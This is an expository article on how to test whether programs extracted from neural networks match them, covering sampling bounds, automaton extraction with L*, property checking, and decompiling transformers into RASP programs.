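# Checking whether a program extracted from a neural network matches the network

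## What it means for a program to match a network

Program extraction turns a trained neural network, or part of one, into a short program that a person can read and run. Computer scientists were extracting decision trees from networks in the 1990s. More recent work extracts Python, formulas or code in small purpose-built languages from transformers, the networks behind language models. Extraction is useful because anyone who programs can understand ten lines of code, whereas nobody can tell what a million numbers compute by looking at them. But a reader can learn about the network from the program only if the two do the same thing, which can be defined in several quite different ways.

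### Networks and extracted programs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a list of constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. (A common choice, ReLU, sets every negative number to zero.) In symbols, layer *i* computes fᵢ(a) = gᵢ(Aᵢa + Bᵢ). The entries of Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the network's weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. The lists that pass from layer to layer are the activations, which depend on the input.

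Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. So even a complete record of a network's inputs and outputs doesn't determine its weights.

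A transformer takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, such as word pieces in a language model or single digits or letters in a toy task. It turns each token into a list of numbers encoding the token and its position, and its layers then update these lists. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. For every position, a head computes how much weight to give each position available to it, then takes a weighted average of the information there. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward block add their results to each position's list instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. A last step converts the lists into scores for the possible outputs, and the output with the highest score is the prediction.

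An extracted program is a readable, executable description of a trained network, meant to reproduce what the network does. Occasionally, the way a network is trained ensures a match. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) constrained transformers during training so that a fixed procedure could rewrite the finished network as an equivalent Python program. For instance, an attention head could look from each position at only one position. Ordinary transformers don't have these constraints, so extracting a program from one usually requires simplifications, which can make the program behave differently from the network.

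### What "they match" leaves open

A claim that a program matches a network has a definite meaning only if it specifies which inputs it covers, how close the outputs must be, and whether the intermediate steps must also correspond.

Jagielski and colleagues were studying how an attacker might copy a model by querying it, which raises the same problem of definition. They score a copy by the probability that it agrees with the original:

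Pr over x drawn from D of [ S(copy(x), original(x)) = 1 ]

D is a probability distribution over inputs, and S is a rule for what counts as agreement. The same two systems can get a different score if D or S changes. Only a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input scores 1 for every choice of D and S.

The usual rule for classifiers requires only that the program and the network give the same top answer. Under that rule, a network that gives "yes" a probability of 51% agrees with a program that gives it 99%. A stricter rule would require the two probabilities to differ by at most some small ε. For sequences, the rule must also specify whether to score each position or the whole string. If a program agrees with the network 99% of the time at each of 50 positions, and disagreements are independent, it agrees on the whole string only about 60% of the time.

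In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) define match accuracy as the share of sampled inputs on which the program and the network make the same top prediction at every position where the network received a training signal. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They sample random strings up to length 150 and accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90%. This is a strict test of each string, but it is lenient overall because up to one in ten strings can fail.

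### How much a clean test run tells you

Suppose a network and a program each read 10 bits and return one bit, and they disagree on exactly one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Their match accuracy over all inputs is 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%. If a tester picks 100 inputs at random, with repeats allowed, each pick misses the disagreement with probability 1,023/1,024. The probability that all 100 picks miss it, so that the tester measures a match accuracy of 100%, is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

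With 10 input bits, a tester can quickly compare the program and the network on all 1,024 inputs. With 100 bits there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs, too many to run, so testing can miss rare disagreements. These can occur even when the network is small and ordinary. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a two-layer network only 3k neurons wide can return zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. With 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network nine neurons wide can return a nonzero value on only one input in 16.8 million. In the worst case, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs needs on the order of 16.8 million queries to find such an input.

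What a clean run does provide is an upper limit on how often the two disagree. Call the true disagreement rate p. The chance of n independent tests all passing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a disagreement, the rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is 3% for 100 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if the true rate were above 3/n, all n tests would agree less than 5% of the time. The 10-bit pair has a disagreement rate just under 0.1%, so 3,000 random tests would still miss the bad input about one time in twenty.

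The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent and the researcher chose the program before drawing the test inputs. A thousand small variations on one string count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests. If the researcher extracts fifty candidate programs and keeps the one that happened to pass, 3/n is too low, and that program needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

The 3/n limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs, and the assumption most likely to fail in practice is that inputs in use come from that same distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the disagreement rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. When k is 2, the limit only doubles, but even a simple change in the inputs can make k enormous. Suppose the test inputs are strings of 100 fair coin flips, and the network is then used on strings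 in which each bit is independently a one with probability 0.9. The all-ones string is now (0.9/0.5)¹⁰⁰ times as likely as before, a factor of about 3 × 10²⁵. Multiplying a limit of 0.1% by that factor gives a value far above 100%, which doesn't constrain the disagreement rate in use.

### Same outputs, different steps

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Here are two programs that compute it.

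```python
def flip(bits):
    p = 0
    for b in bits:
        if b == 1:
            p = 1 - p
    return p

def count(bits):
    total = sum(bits)
    return total % 2
```

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the running bit in `flip` goes 1, 1, 0, 1, while `count` adds the digits to get 3 and takes the remainder after division by 2. Both return 1. The two programs agree on every input of every length because each 1 in the input flips the running bit and switches the total between odd and even, so no test of outputs can distinguish them.

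`flip` and `count` still compute differently. `flip` remembers a single bit, which can't distinguish one earlier 1 from three, while `count` has no running bit. If a network adds up all the ones in a single attention step, none of its activations holds the parity of the first three symbols, because the symbols stay separate until the head adds them all together. Someone who took `flip` as a description of how that network works would look for a running parity bit that the network doesn't have.

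The difference has practical consequences for trained networks. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote counting and flipping programs for parity in a language that compiles to transformer weights. The full compiled programs all made no errors on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The researchers then removed every rule that goes unused on strings of up to 20 bits, to see what a network might fail to learn from such a training set. The stripped counting program could handle longer strings with few ones, but it failed on strings with more ones than any training string contained, because it had no rules for those totals. A stripped flipping program that locates neighbours by relative position worked at every length. Transformers trained in the normal way, from inputs and answers alone, behaved like the stripped counting program.

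Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had found much the same on longer strings. Their best transformers exceeded 99% accuracy on parity when the 100 bits were fair coin flips. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from one half, and was poor on strings with unusual numbers of ones. Fewer than one in 10,000 strings of fair coin flips has under 30 or over 70 ones, so a tester who draws 3,000 strings from the training distribution will probably not see any. Liu and colleagues offer counting as one possible explanation. The pattern of errors in both experiments is decent evidence of the method, but weaker than finding the count inside the network.

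A single transformer layer can run the counting program, as both papers say, but only up to a fixed input length and with a feed-forward block large enough to cover every total that can occur. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer computes parity in general and that two layers are the minimum. Whether the one-layer network "computes parity" therefore depends on which inputs the claim covers.

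The same is true of tasks other than parity. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined the shuffles. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and the method sometimes made a significant difference on long sequences. The researchers told the methods apart by reading the activations and by overwriting them to see how the answer changed.

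### Four standards

The choices about inputs, tolerance and steps leave room for many definitions of a match. Most published checks fall under one of four standards.

- Agreement on the training distribution. The tester draws inputs the way the training data came about and reports match accuracy. This is the cheapest check, and the 3/n bound applies to it directly.
- Agreement off the training distribution. The tester picks inputs that training rarely or never supplied, such as longer strings or strings with a different mix of symbols, or searches deliberately for a counterexample, a concrete input on which program and network disagree.
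- Agreement under internal intervention. The tester changes an activation inside the network, makes the corresponding change to a variable in the program, and checks that the outputs still agree.
- Proved agreement on every input. The tester states a domain and establishes, by running all of it or by a mathematical argument, that no counterexample exists in it.

Off-distribution testing has no natural stopping point. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data available when it was made from how well it succeeds on new data. New data includes both fresh samples of the same kind and observations sought out to break the explanation. A program can pass on inputs double the training length and fail at triple, so off-distribution results cover only the shifts that someone tested.

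Intervention tests are based on causal abstraction. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, a simple model abstracts a network if each of the model's variables corresponds to a group of the network's components, and changes to the model correspond systematically to changes to the network. A common version of the test copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. The score is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the program predicts. A perfect score is not conclusive, because incompatible programs can both get one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the parity of two bits. They tested only two candidate algorithms, which were incompatible, and each got a perfect score at several locations in the network.

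Proof removes the doubt about rare inputs, but it can be computationally hard. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Particular networks may be much easier than the worst case, and proving something weaker, such as a lower limit on a network's accuracy, may be enough.

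Meeting a later standard in the list does not guarantee meeting the earlier ones. `flip` and `count` provably agree on every input, and therefore on and off any training distribution, yet they differ in their steps. Conversely, a program can pass thousands of interventions on sampled inputs and still disagree with the network on a single unsampled input out of 1,024.

### Matching the network and being right about the task

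All four standards compare a program with a network, without measuring whether either gives the right answer. Jagielski and colleagues call agreement with the original "fidelity" and correctness on the task "accuracy". They point out that the two conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to reproduce them.

A transformer might learn to compute parity by counting ones, but make mistakes on strings with more than 20 of them. The `count` program always computes parity correctly, so it doesn't match the network on any string the network gets wrong. Someone who checked the program against the true answers would find no errors and might conclude that the network can be trusted with long strings. A faithful program would be less tidy because it would have to reproduce the network's mistakes.

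In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reported the accuracy of extracted decision trees separately from their agreement with the networks. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the tree on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a task of recognizing promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the network scored 90.6% and the tree 87.6%. With those scores on a yes-or-no task, agreement could be anywhere from 78.2% to 97.0%, depending on how often the two err on the same cases. The measured agreement was 85.7%, so the tree was right where the network was wrong on roughly 6% of test cases, and wrong where the network was right on roughly 9%.

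## Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Craven and Shavlik's decision trees use a fixed set of input features, so they can't describe a network that reads strings of any length. Since the early 1990s, researchers have usually extracted finite automata from such networks. The best-known modern method, from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), searches hard for strings on which the automaton and network disagree. It often finds them, but finding none doesn't establish a match.

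### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the state vector h, and computes the next vector from the current one and the incoming symbol: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). GRUs and LSTMs are two widely used designs for g. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the final vector into "accept" or "reject". The strings a network accepts make up its language.

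A deterministic finite automaton does the same job with a finite list of states. It has a start state, a table giving the next state for every state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The parity program `flip` is an automaton whose two states are the values of its running bit.

An RNN's state vector can take an enormous number of values, so extracting an automaton means grouping vectors. If two strings lead to exactly the same vector, the network gives the same outputs for any continuation, so the strings can safely share one automaton state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this rule to extract automata from networks trained on parity. Merging vectors that are only close together is riskier, because they can lead to different answers several symbols later.

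Older methods chose the grouping in advance. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each coordinate into equal intervals, so even two intervals per coordinate give 2⁵⁰ cells for a vector of 50 numbers. Weiss and colleagues start with a single group and split it only when a test on the network shows that a split is needed.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on a "teacher" that can answer whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample. Given correct answers, L* finds the smallest automaton for any language that a finite automaton can recognize. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

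L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row corresponds to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and each entry shows whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. L* treats two prefixes with identical rows as the same state until a new suffix gives them different entries.

For example, to learn the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones, L* begins with the empty string as its only state and its only suffix, then queries the one-symbol strings 0 and 1. The string 0 gets the same answer as the empty string, but 1 gets a different one, so 1 becomes a second state. L* then queries 10 and 11.

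| Prefix | In the language? | Role in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | start state |
| 1 | yes | second state |
| 0 | no | same as the start state |
| 10 | yes | same as the second state |
| 11 | no | same as the start state |

Every extension now matches a known state, so the table is "closed" and L* can read the transitions from it. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. This automaton is correct, so the first equivalence query succeeds.

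The appendix to *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses a harder language, the strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. An automaton for this language needs four states, but the first closed table gives only two, because a and b are both outside the language and so have the same row. The resulting automaton rejects bb, which is in the language. Once L* has bb as a counterexample, it can add the suffix b, which separates a from b because ab is outside the language and bb is in it. If the teacher had wrongly approved the two-state automaton, L* would have stopped there.

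### Answering the equivalence query

When the teacher is an RNN, running the network on a string answers a membership query. An exact equivalence query would require checking infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second finite model built from the network's state vectors.

The method partitions the space of vectors into regions, starting with one, and explores outwards from the network's initial vector. The first vector explored in each region determines that region's transitions. The result is an abstraction, a rough automaton whose states are the regions. During the exploration, the method also traces the same strings through the L* automaton and records which of its states corresponds to each region.

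During the exploration, the network and the L* automaton may classify the current string differently. That string is then a counterexample and is returned to L*. One region may also be paired with two different states of the L* automaton. Because L* always proposes a smallest automaton, some suffix must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The researchers append that suffix to the strings that reached the region and run the results on the network. If the network and the automaton classify any of these longer strings differently, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network distinguishes vectors that the region groups together, so the region is too coarse. The researchers then split it with a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between sets of points, and restart the exploration.

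For the parity automaton, the empty string and the string 1 both start in the only region but belong to different states. The network, like the automaton, rejects the first and accepts the second, so the region must be split. If the new boundary separates the vectors correctly, the next exploration covers the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, finds no conflict and stops. The method has then accepted an automaton after exploring no string longer than two symbols.

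To avoid stopping this early, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer. They cut along the ten coordinates where the conflicting vectors differ most, which creates up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. If the process runs too long, they stop it and keep the last automaton that L* proposed.

### Counterexamples in networks with perfect test scores

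The method is fast on simple languages. The seven Tomita languages, a benchmark from 1982, use two symbols and need automata with at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with 100 units on each language and recovered all seven target automata, each in under two seconds. They also trained nine GRUs with 50, 100 or 500 units on random ten-state languages over three symbols. Six of those extractions reached a 30-second time limit, but eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols.

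Weiss and colleagues trained three other networks that reached 100% accuracy on their training sets of 20,000 or 40,000 strings and on their test sets of 2,000. Extraction still found short strings that each network wrongly accepted.

| Intended language | Network | A wrongly accepted string | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM, 100 units | `25.net` | 1.6 s |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | LSTM, 100 units | `aca11` | 85.4 s |
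| JSON lists without nesting | GRU, 100 units | `[0,F` | 8.4 s |

In the digits case, L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. Someone checking it only against the task would have given it a perfect score and stopped there. The search of the network's state space continued for another 85 seconds and found `aca11`, a string on which the automaton and the network disagreed. After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set. The extraction never produced a usable program for the email network, where an automaton with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings.

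Random testing is much worse at finding such strings. In 400 seconds it found no counterexample for the email network beyond the one supplied at the start. Weiss and colleagues also compared the two approaches on balanced parentheses mixed with letters. No finite automaton can recognize this language exactly, because nesting can go arbitrarily deep. The state-space search produced automata that were correct to eight levels of nesting for both a GRU and an LSTM. Random testing produced automata that were correct to two levels for the GRU and three for the LSTM.

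### When both models are wrong

An exploration that ends without a conflict shows that the L* automaton and the abstraction agree. But both are guesses about the network, since L* generalizes from a finite table and the abstraction generalizes from one vector per region. Suppose a network tracks parity correctly for 30 symbols and rejects everything longer. The short exploration above would end without a conflict and the parity automaton would be accepted, though the network gives a different answer on every longer string with an odd number of ones. A finer partition makes this kind of mistake less likely but does not rule it out, and Weiss and colleagues say that convergence guarantees nothing about the network.

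In experiments by Weiss and colleagues, 36 of 54 extractions from networks trained on random languages ended with exactly the target automaton. In one of the other 18, the method accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. They report the agreement between automaton and network only as an average over three networks. If the other two automata were near perfect, the two-state one agreed with its network on only about 73% of the training strings.

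Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, found the same weakness when they applied the method to one-layer transformers. Transformers have no recurrent state, so they used the activations just before the final output step instead. They trained on strings of 32 symbols and measured agreement on the last ten positions of strings of 100. For five of seven languages, all three runs returned the exact target automaton within 0.3 seconds. In one of those five, which tracks a walker on a row of three squares, the transformers still disagreed with the automaton at 5% of the measured positions. On parity, which the transformers hadn't learned beyond the training length, two of the three runs stopped within a quarter of a second without being cut off, and average agreement across all three was 49.6%.

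*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains an RNN to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from the RNN. This adds a second possible source of mismatch, because the RNN may differ from the transformer.

### Sampling with a stated error rate

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, took a different approach and kept L* but answered the equivalence query by random sampling. A proposed automaton passes if it agrees with the network on every string in a fresh sample. This makes the result "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement rate is below ε. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the sample size for the i-th equivalence query:

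rᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(i · ln 2 − ln δ)⌉

With ε = δ = 0.05, the first query needs 74 strings and the tenth needs 199. The 3/n bound gives about 60, which is too few when L* can submit many proposals. Under the formula, a bad automaton passes round i with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities sum to at most δ over any number of rounds.

The process may never end, because an RNN's language may have no exact automaton. Mayr therefore caps the number of states and the length of queries. If the process hits a cap, the last automaton has failed its test, but the result still carries information. With k disagreements among r strings, the error bound at confidence 1 − δ becomes

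ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k)

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings from r. Three disagreements in 199 strings give a bound of 8.7% instead of 5%. In one experiment Mayr used an LSTM so badly trained that it was wrong on 43% of test strings. Twenty capped runs produced six different automata, and their measured disagreement with the network was below 5%. The automata were fairly faithful to a network that had failed at its task.

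Like the 3/n bound, the PAC guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the samples were drawn. Uniformly random strings over 26 letters and two parentheses hardly ever contain deep balanced nesting, so an automaton that is wrong on every deeply nested string can still pass a test on random samples. This is why random sampling did so badly on the parentheses networks.

### Checking one property

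Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) ask a narrower question than whether the automaton matches the network everywhere. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, they start with a specification, an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept, and check whether the network accepts any others.

Whenever L* proposes an automaton, the method checks it against the specification, which standard algorithms can do exactly. If the proposal accepts a forbidden string, the method runs that string on the network. If the network accepts it too, the violation is confirmed and the method stops. If the network rejects it, the method returns the string to L* as a counterexample. When the proposal satisfies the specification, the method samples random strings to look for any that the network accepts and the proposal rejects. If it finds none, it gives a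 probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that the network satisfies the specification.

The paper compares this method with plain random sampling and with extracting a full automaton first and checking that. The tests covered 30 LSTMs and 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violating string | Average membership queries |
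|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was fastest, and its violations were short enough to study. In 81 of the 109 cases, repeating a loop in the extracted automaton produced a family of further violations. But random sampling found violations for more specifications, so the property-directed method missed violations for at least 13 specifications.

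A confirmed violation is valid even if the automaton is a poor match for the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven RNNs to recognize chains of people who had met in the right order, with an average test accuracy of 99%. The specification required only that neighbours in the chain had met at some time. For each network, they used an extracted automaton with only two states to find a violating chain of two people. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, search for violations more directly by learning an approximate automaton for only those strings that the network accepts and the property forbids.

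Recent work extends extraction to sequences of numbers, where the alphabet is infinite. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) learn automata from recorded runs of the network, without making queries. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extract automata that can store a few input values and compare later ones with them. They accept an automaton if it disagrees with the LSTM or transformer on at most 30 of 600 fresh samples, which gives 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 90% of the sampled distribution.

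Hong and colleagues also check robustness, meaning whether a small change to an input can flip the answer. They ran 190 combinations of task, network and measure of change. Of these, 142 ended with a change that flipped both the network's answer and the automaton's, and another 38 ended with an accepted automaton. The runs also produced 1,837 changes that flipped the automaton's answer but not the network's, which would have been false alarms if nobody had tested them on the network. It is harder to catch changes that flip the network's answer but not the automaton's, and Hong and colleagues note that their robustness guarantee applies only to the automaton.

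### Limits on exact comparison

For some kinds of idealized networks, no algorithm can answer the equivalence query exactly. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether two RNNs assign the same weight to every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend this result to comparing an RNN with a probabilistic automaton. Their networks output probabilities and have one hidden layer, ReLU activations and rational weights.

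The proof builds an RNN that simulates an arbitrary computer program, storing the program's memory in the digits of the RNN's activations. While the program runs, the RNN gives the string a probability of one half of ending at each step. A one-state automaton can assign that same probability at every step, forever. The RNN and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

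Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but still EXP-hard, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. Marzouk and de la Higuera also consider networks whose probabilities over all strings sum to one. For these, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs between network and automaton by more than a given amount. With a length limit, that question is NP-hard, and it is also NP-hard for LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in two bits.

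The undecidability proof assumes activations with unlimited digits, which no real network has. It also concerns probabilities, whereas Weiss and colleagues studied networks that accept or reject strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can compare a finite automaton with the set of strings that an RNN scores above a threshold. At finite precision an RNN has finitely many states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. But the state of the LSTM that accepted `aca11` consists of 400 numbers, which at 32 bits each allows 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ different states.

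## Transformers decompiled into RASP programs

Transformers lack the recurrent state vectors that automaton extraction relies on, so researchers often write programs for them in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP models an attention head with `select`, which marks the positions each position attends to, and `aggregate`, which averages a variable over those positions. Its elementwise operations apply one function at every position, as a feed-forward block does.

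Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a program that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are x. On the string xacx, an elementwise operation marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. Averaging over all positions up to the current one then gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Their compiler, Tracr, turns RASP code like this into transformer weights. Decompiling turns weights back into code, which is harder because training doesn't keep a network's variables neatly separated.

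### Networks built to be decompiled

Friedman and colleagues avoided the difficulty by constraining the network. In their Transformer Programs, every variable has its own place in the residual stream. Each head reads variables from fixed places and writes its result to a new one. Each feed-forward block reads only two variables, so a lookup table can describe the block completely. Training adjusts the probabilities of the options for each choice, such as which variable a head reads. After training, the researchers keep the most likely option for each choice and translate the resulting network into Python.

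On strings of at most 8 or 16 symbols, the networks reached over 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks. The lowest accuracy was 75.7%, on listing symbols in order of frequency. Even on that task, the program matches the network exactly, so a programmer can trace the network's mistakes with an ordinary debugger.

However, the programs can be hard to follow. One sorting program is about 300 lines long and uses rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. The constraints also reduce accuracy. The gap between Transformer Programs and standard transformers grew with longer strings and larger vocabularies, exceeding 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The method can't explain a network already trained without the constraints.

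Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, worked with compiled networks, for which the original program is known. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to write the code from the compiled weights. They tested this decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two modes, where it predicted each piece of code given either the correct code up to that point or only its own earlier output.

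| | Given the correct code so far | Given its own code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports exact reproduction for over 30% of programs and functional equivalence for over 70%, but the decompiler ran in a different mode for each figure. When it worked from its own output, 47% of its programs were written differently from the original but behaved the same. In one case the original used `abs(x)` and the decompiler wrote `x if x > 0 else 0`. These differ only for negative numbers, and x was a count, so it could never be negative.

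Such coincidences are common among short programs. In a sample of 10,000 training programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had the same text as another. So even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't identify the original program. Thurnherr and Riesen also point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros, whereas training produces dense, unstructured ones. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile.

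### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues decompile small transformers of one to four layers, trained in the standard way. They first rewrite the whole network in a dialect they call D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), then shorten the result. The rewriting can be exact because `aggregate` in D-RASP takes the same kind of weighted average as real attention.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 for the symbol found there and 0 for every other symbol, and `pos` records the position in the same way. The network's residual stream starts as E·token + P·pos, where E and P are matrices of weights. An attention head with weight matrices Q and K computes the score that position i gives to position j as

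(E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tokenⱼ. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each symbol, and each entry is the contribution to the score when one symbol attends to another. A person can read this matrix, but can rarely read Q or K alone. The other three terms pair symbols with positions, or positions with positions. Each term becomes a `select` line in the program.

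The head's output splits the same way, into an average of symbols and an average of positions. The next layer can treat these two new variables just like the first two.

One part of the network gets in the way. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a GPT-2-style transformer applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a list x and divides by its standard deviation:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

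Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the divisor depends on the whole list, the contributions of the separate variables can no longer just be added together. Huang and colleagues replace the division with a fixed scale γ′, which gives (x − mean)·γ′ + β. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

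In a trained network, the replacement is only an approximation. To justify it, Huang and colleagues cite *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which describes removing layer normalization from every GPT-2 model with little loss of performance. But Baroni and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the models, which produced different networks. Huang and colleagues compare their programs with the original network, including its layer normalization, so a poor approximation lowers the match accuracy.

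The exact program is far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, if n variables enter a layer, each head needs n² `select` lines, one for every pair of variables, and n `aggregate` lines. The heads add 4n variables, which brings the total to 5n. Splitting the feed-forward block into one piece per variable adds 5n lines and doubles the number of variables to 10n. Each layer therefore takes 4n² + 9n lines, and the next layer starts with ten times as many variables.

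| Part of the network | Variables going in | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output step | 20,000 | 20,002 |

Together these make 16,201,616 lines. A one-layer network with four heads needs only 56.

### Shortening the program

Most of these lines make little difference to the output, so Huang and colleagues prune them. They give each connection in the network a gate. Closing the gate replaces whatever the connection carried with a learned constant, which holds no information about the input. They train the gates to leave few connections open while keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then the separate paths that remain, and finally individual `select` terms.

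Next they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with primitives, simple operations from a library they wrote by hand. One primitive attends to positions that hold the same symbol, and another attends to the previous position. They accept a primitive only if match accuracy stays high. In the programs they print, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations that produce output scores, and 19% of feed-forward operations. For the rest, a reader has to interpret a heatmap of the matrix or a set of sample inputs and outputs, so some of the programs are short but not fully explained.

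The simplest cases are very clear. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network to find the most frequent letter in a string. The four-layer one is the network with 16,201,616 lines, yet both shrank to essentially the same three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters b, a, b, c, and a separator, after which the network must answer. The empty list `s=[]` means no `select` lines are left, so the first line gives all six positions equal weight. At the separator, `a1` is 2/6 for b and 1/6 for each of a, c and the two markers. The second line turns each letter's share into its score and ignores the markers. Since b has the highest score, the program answers b.

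The second line also multiplies the shares by 10,000, giving scores of about 3,333 for b and 1,667 each for a and c. The last line converts these scores into a probability of almost 100% for b. The network may have given b a much lower probability, but match accuracy depends only on the top answer.

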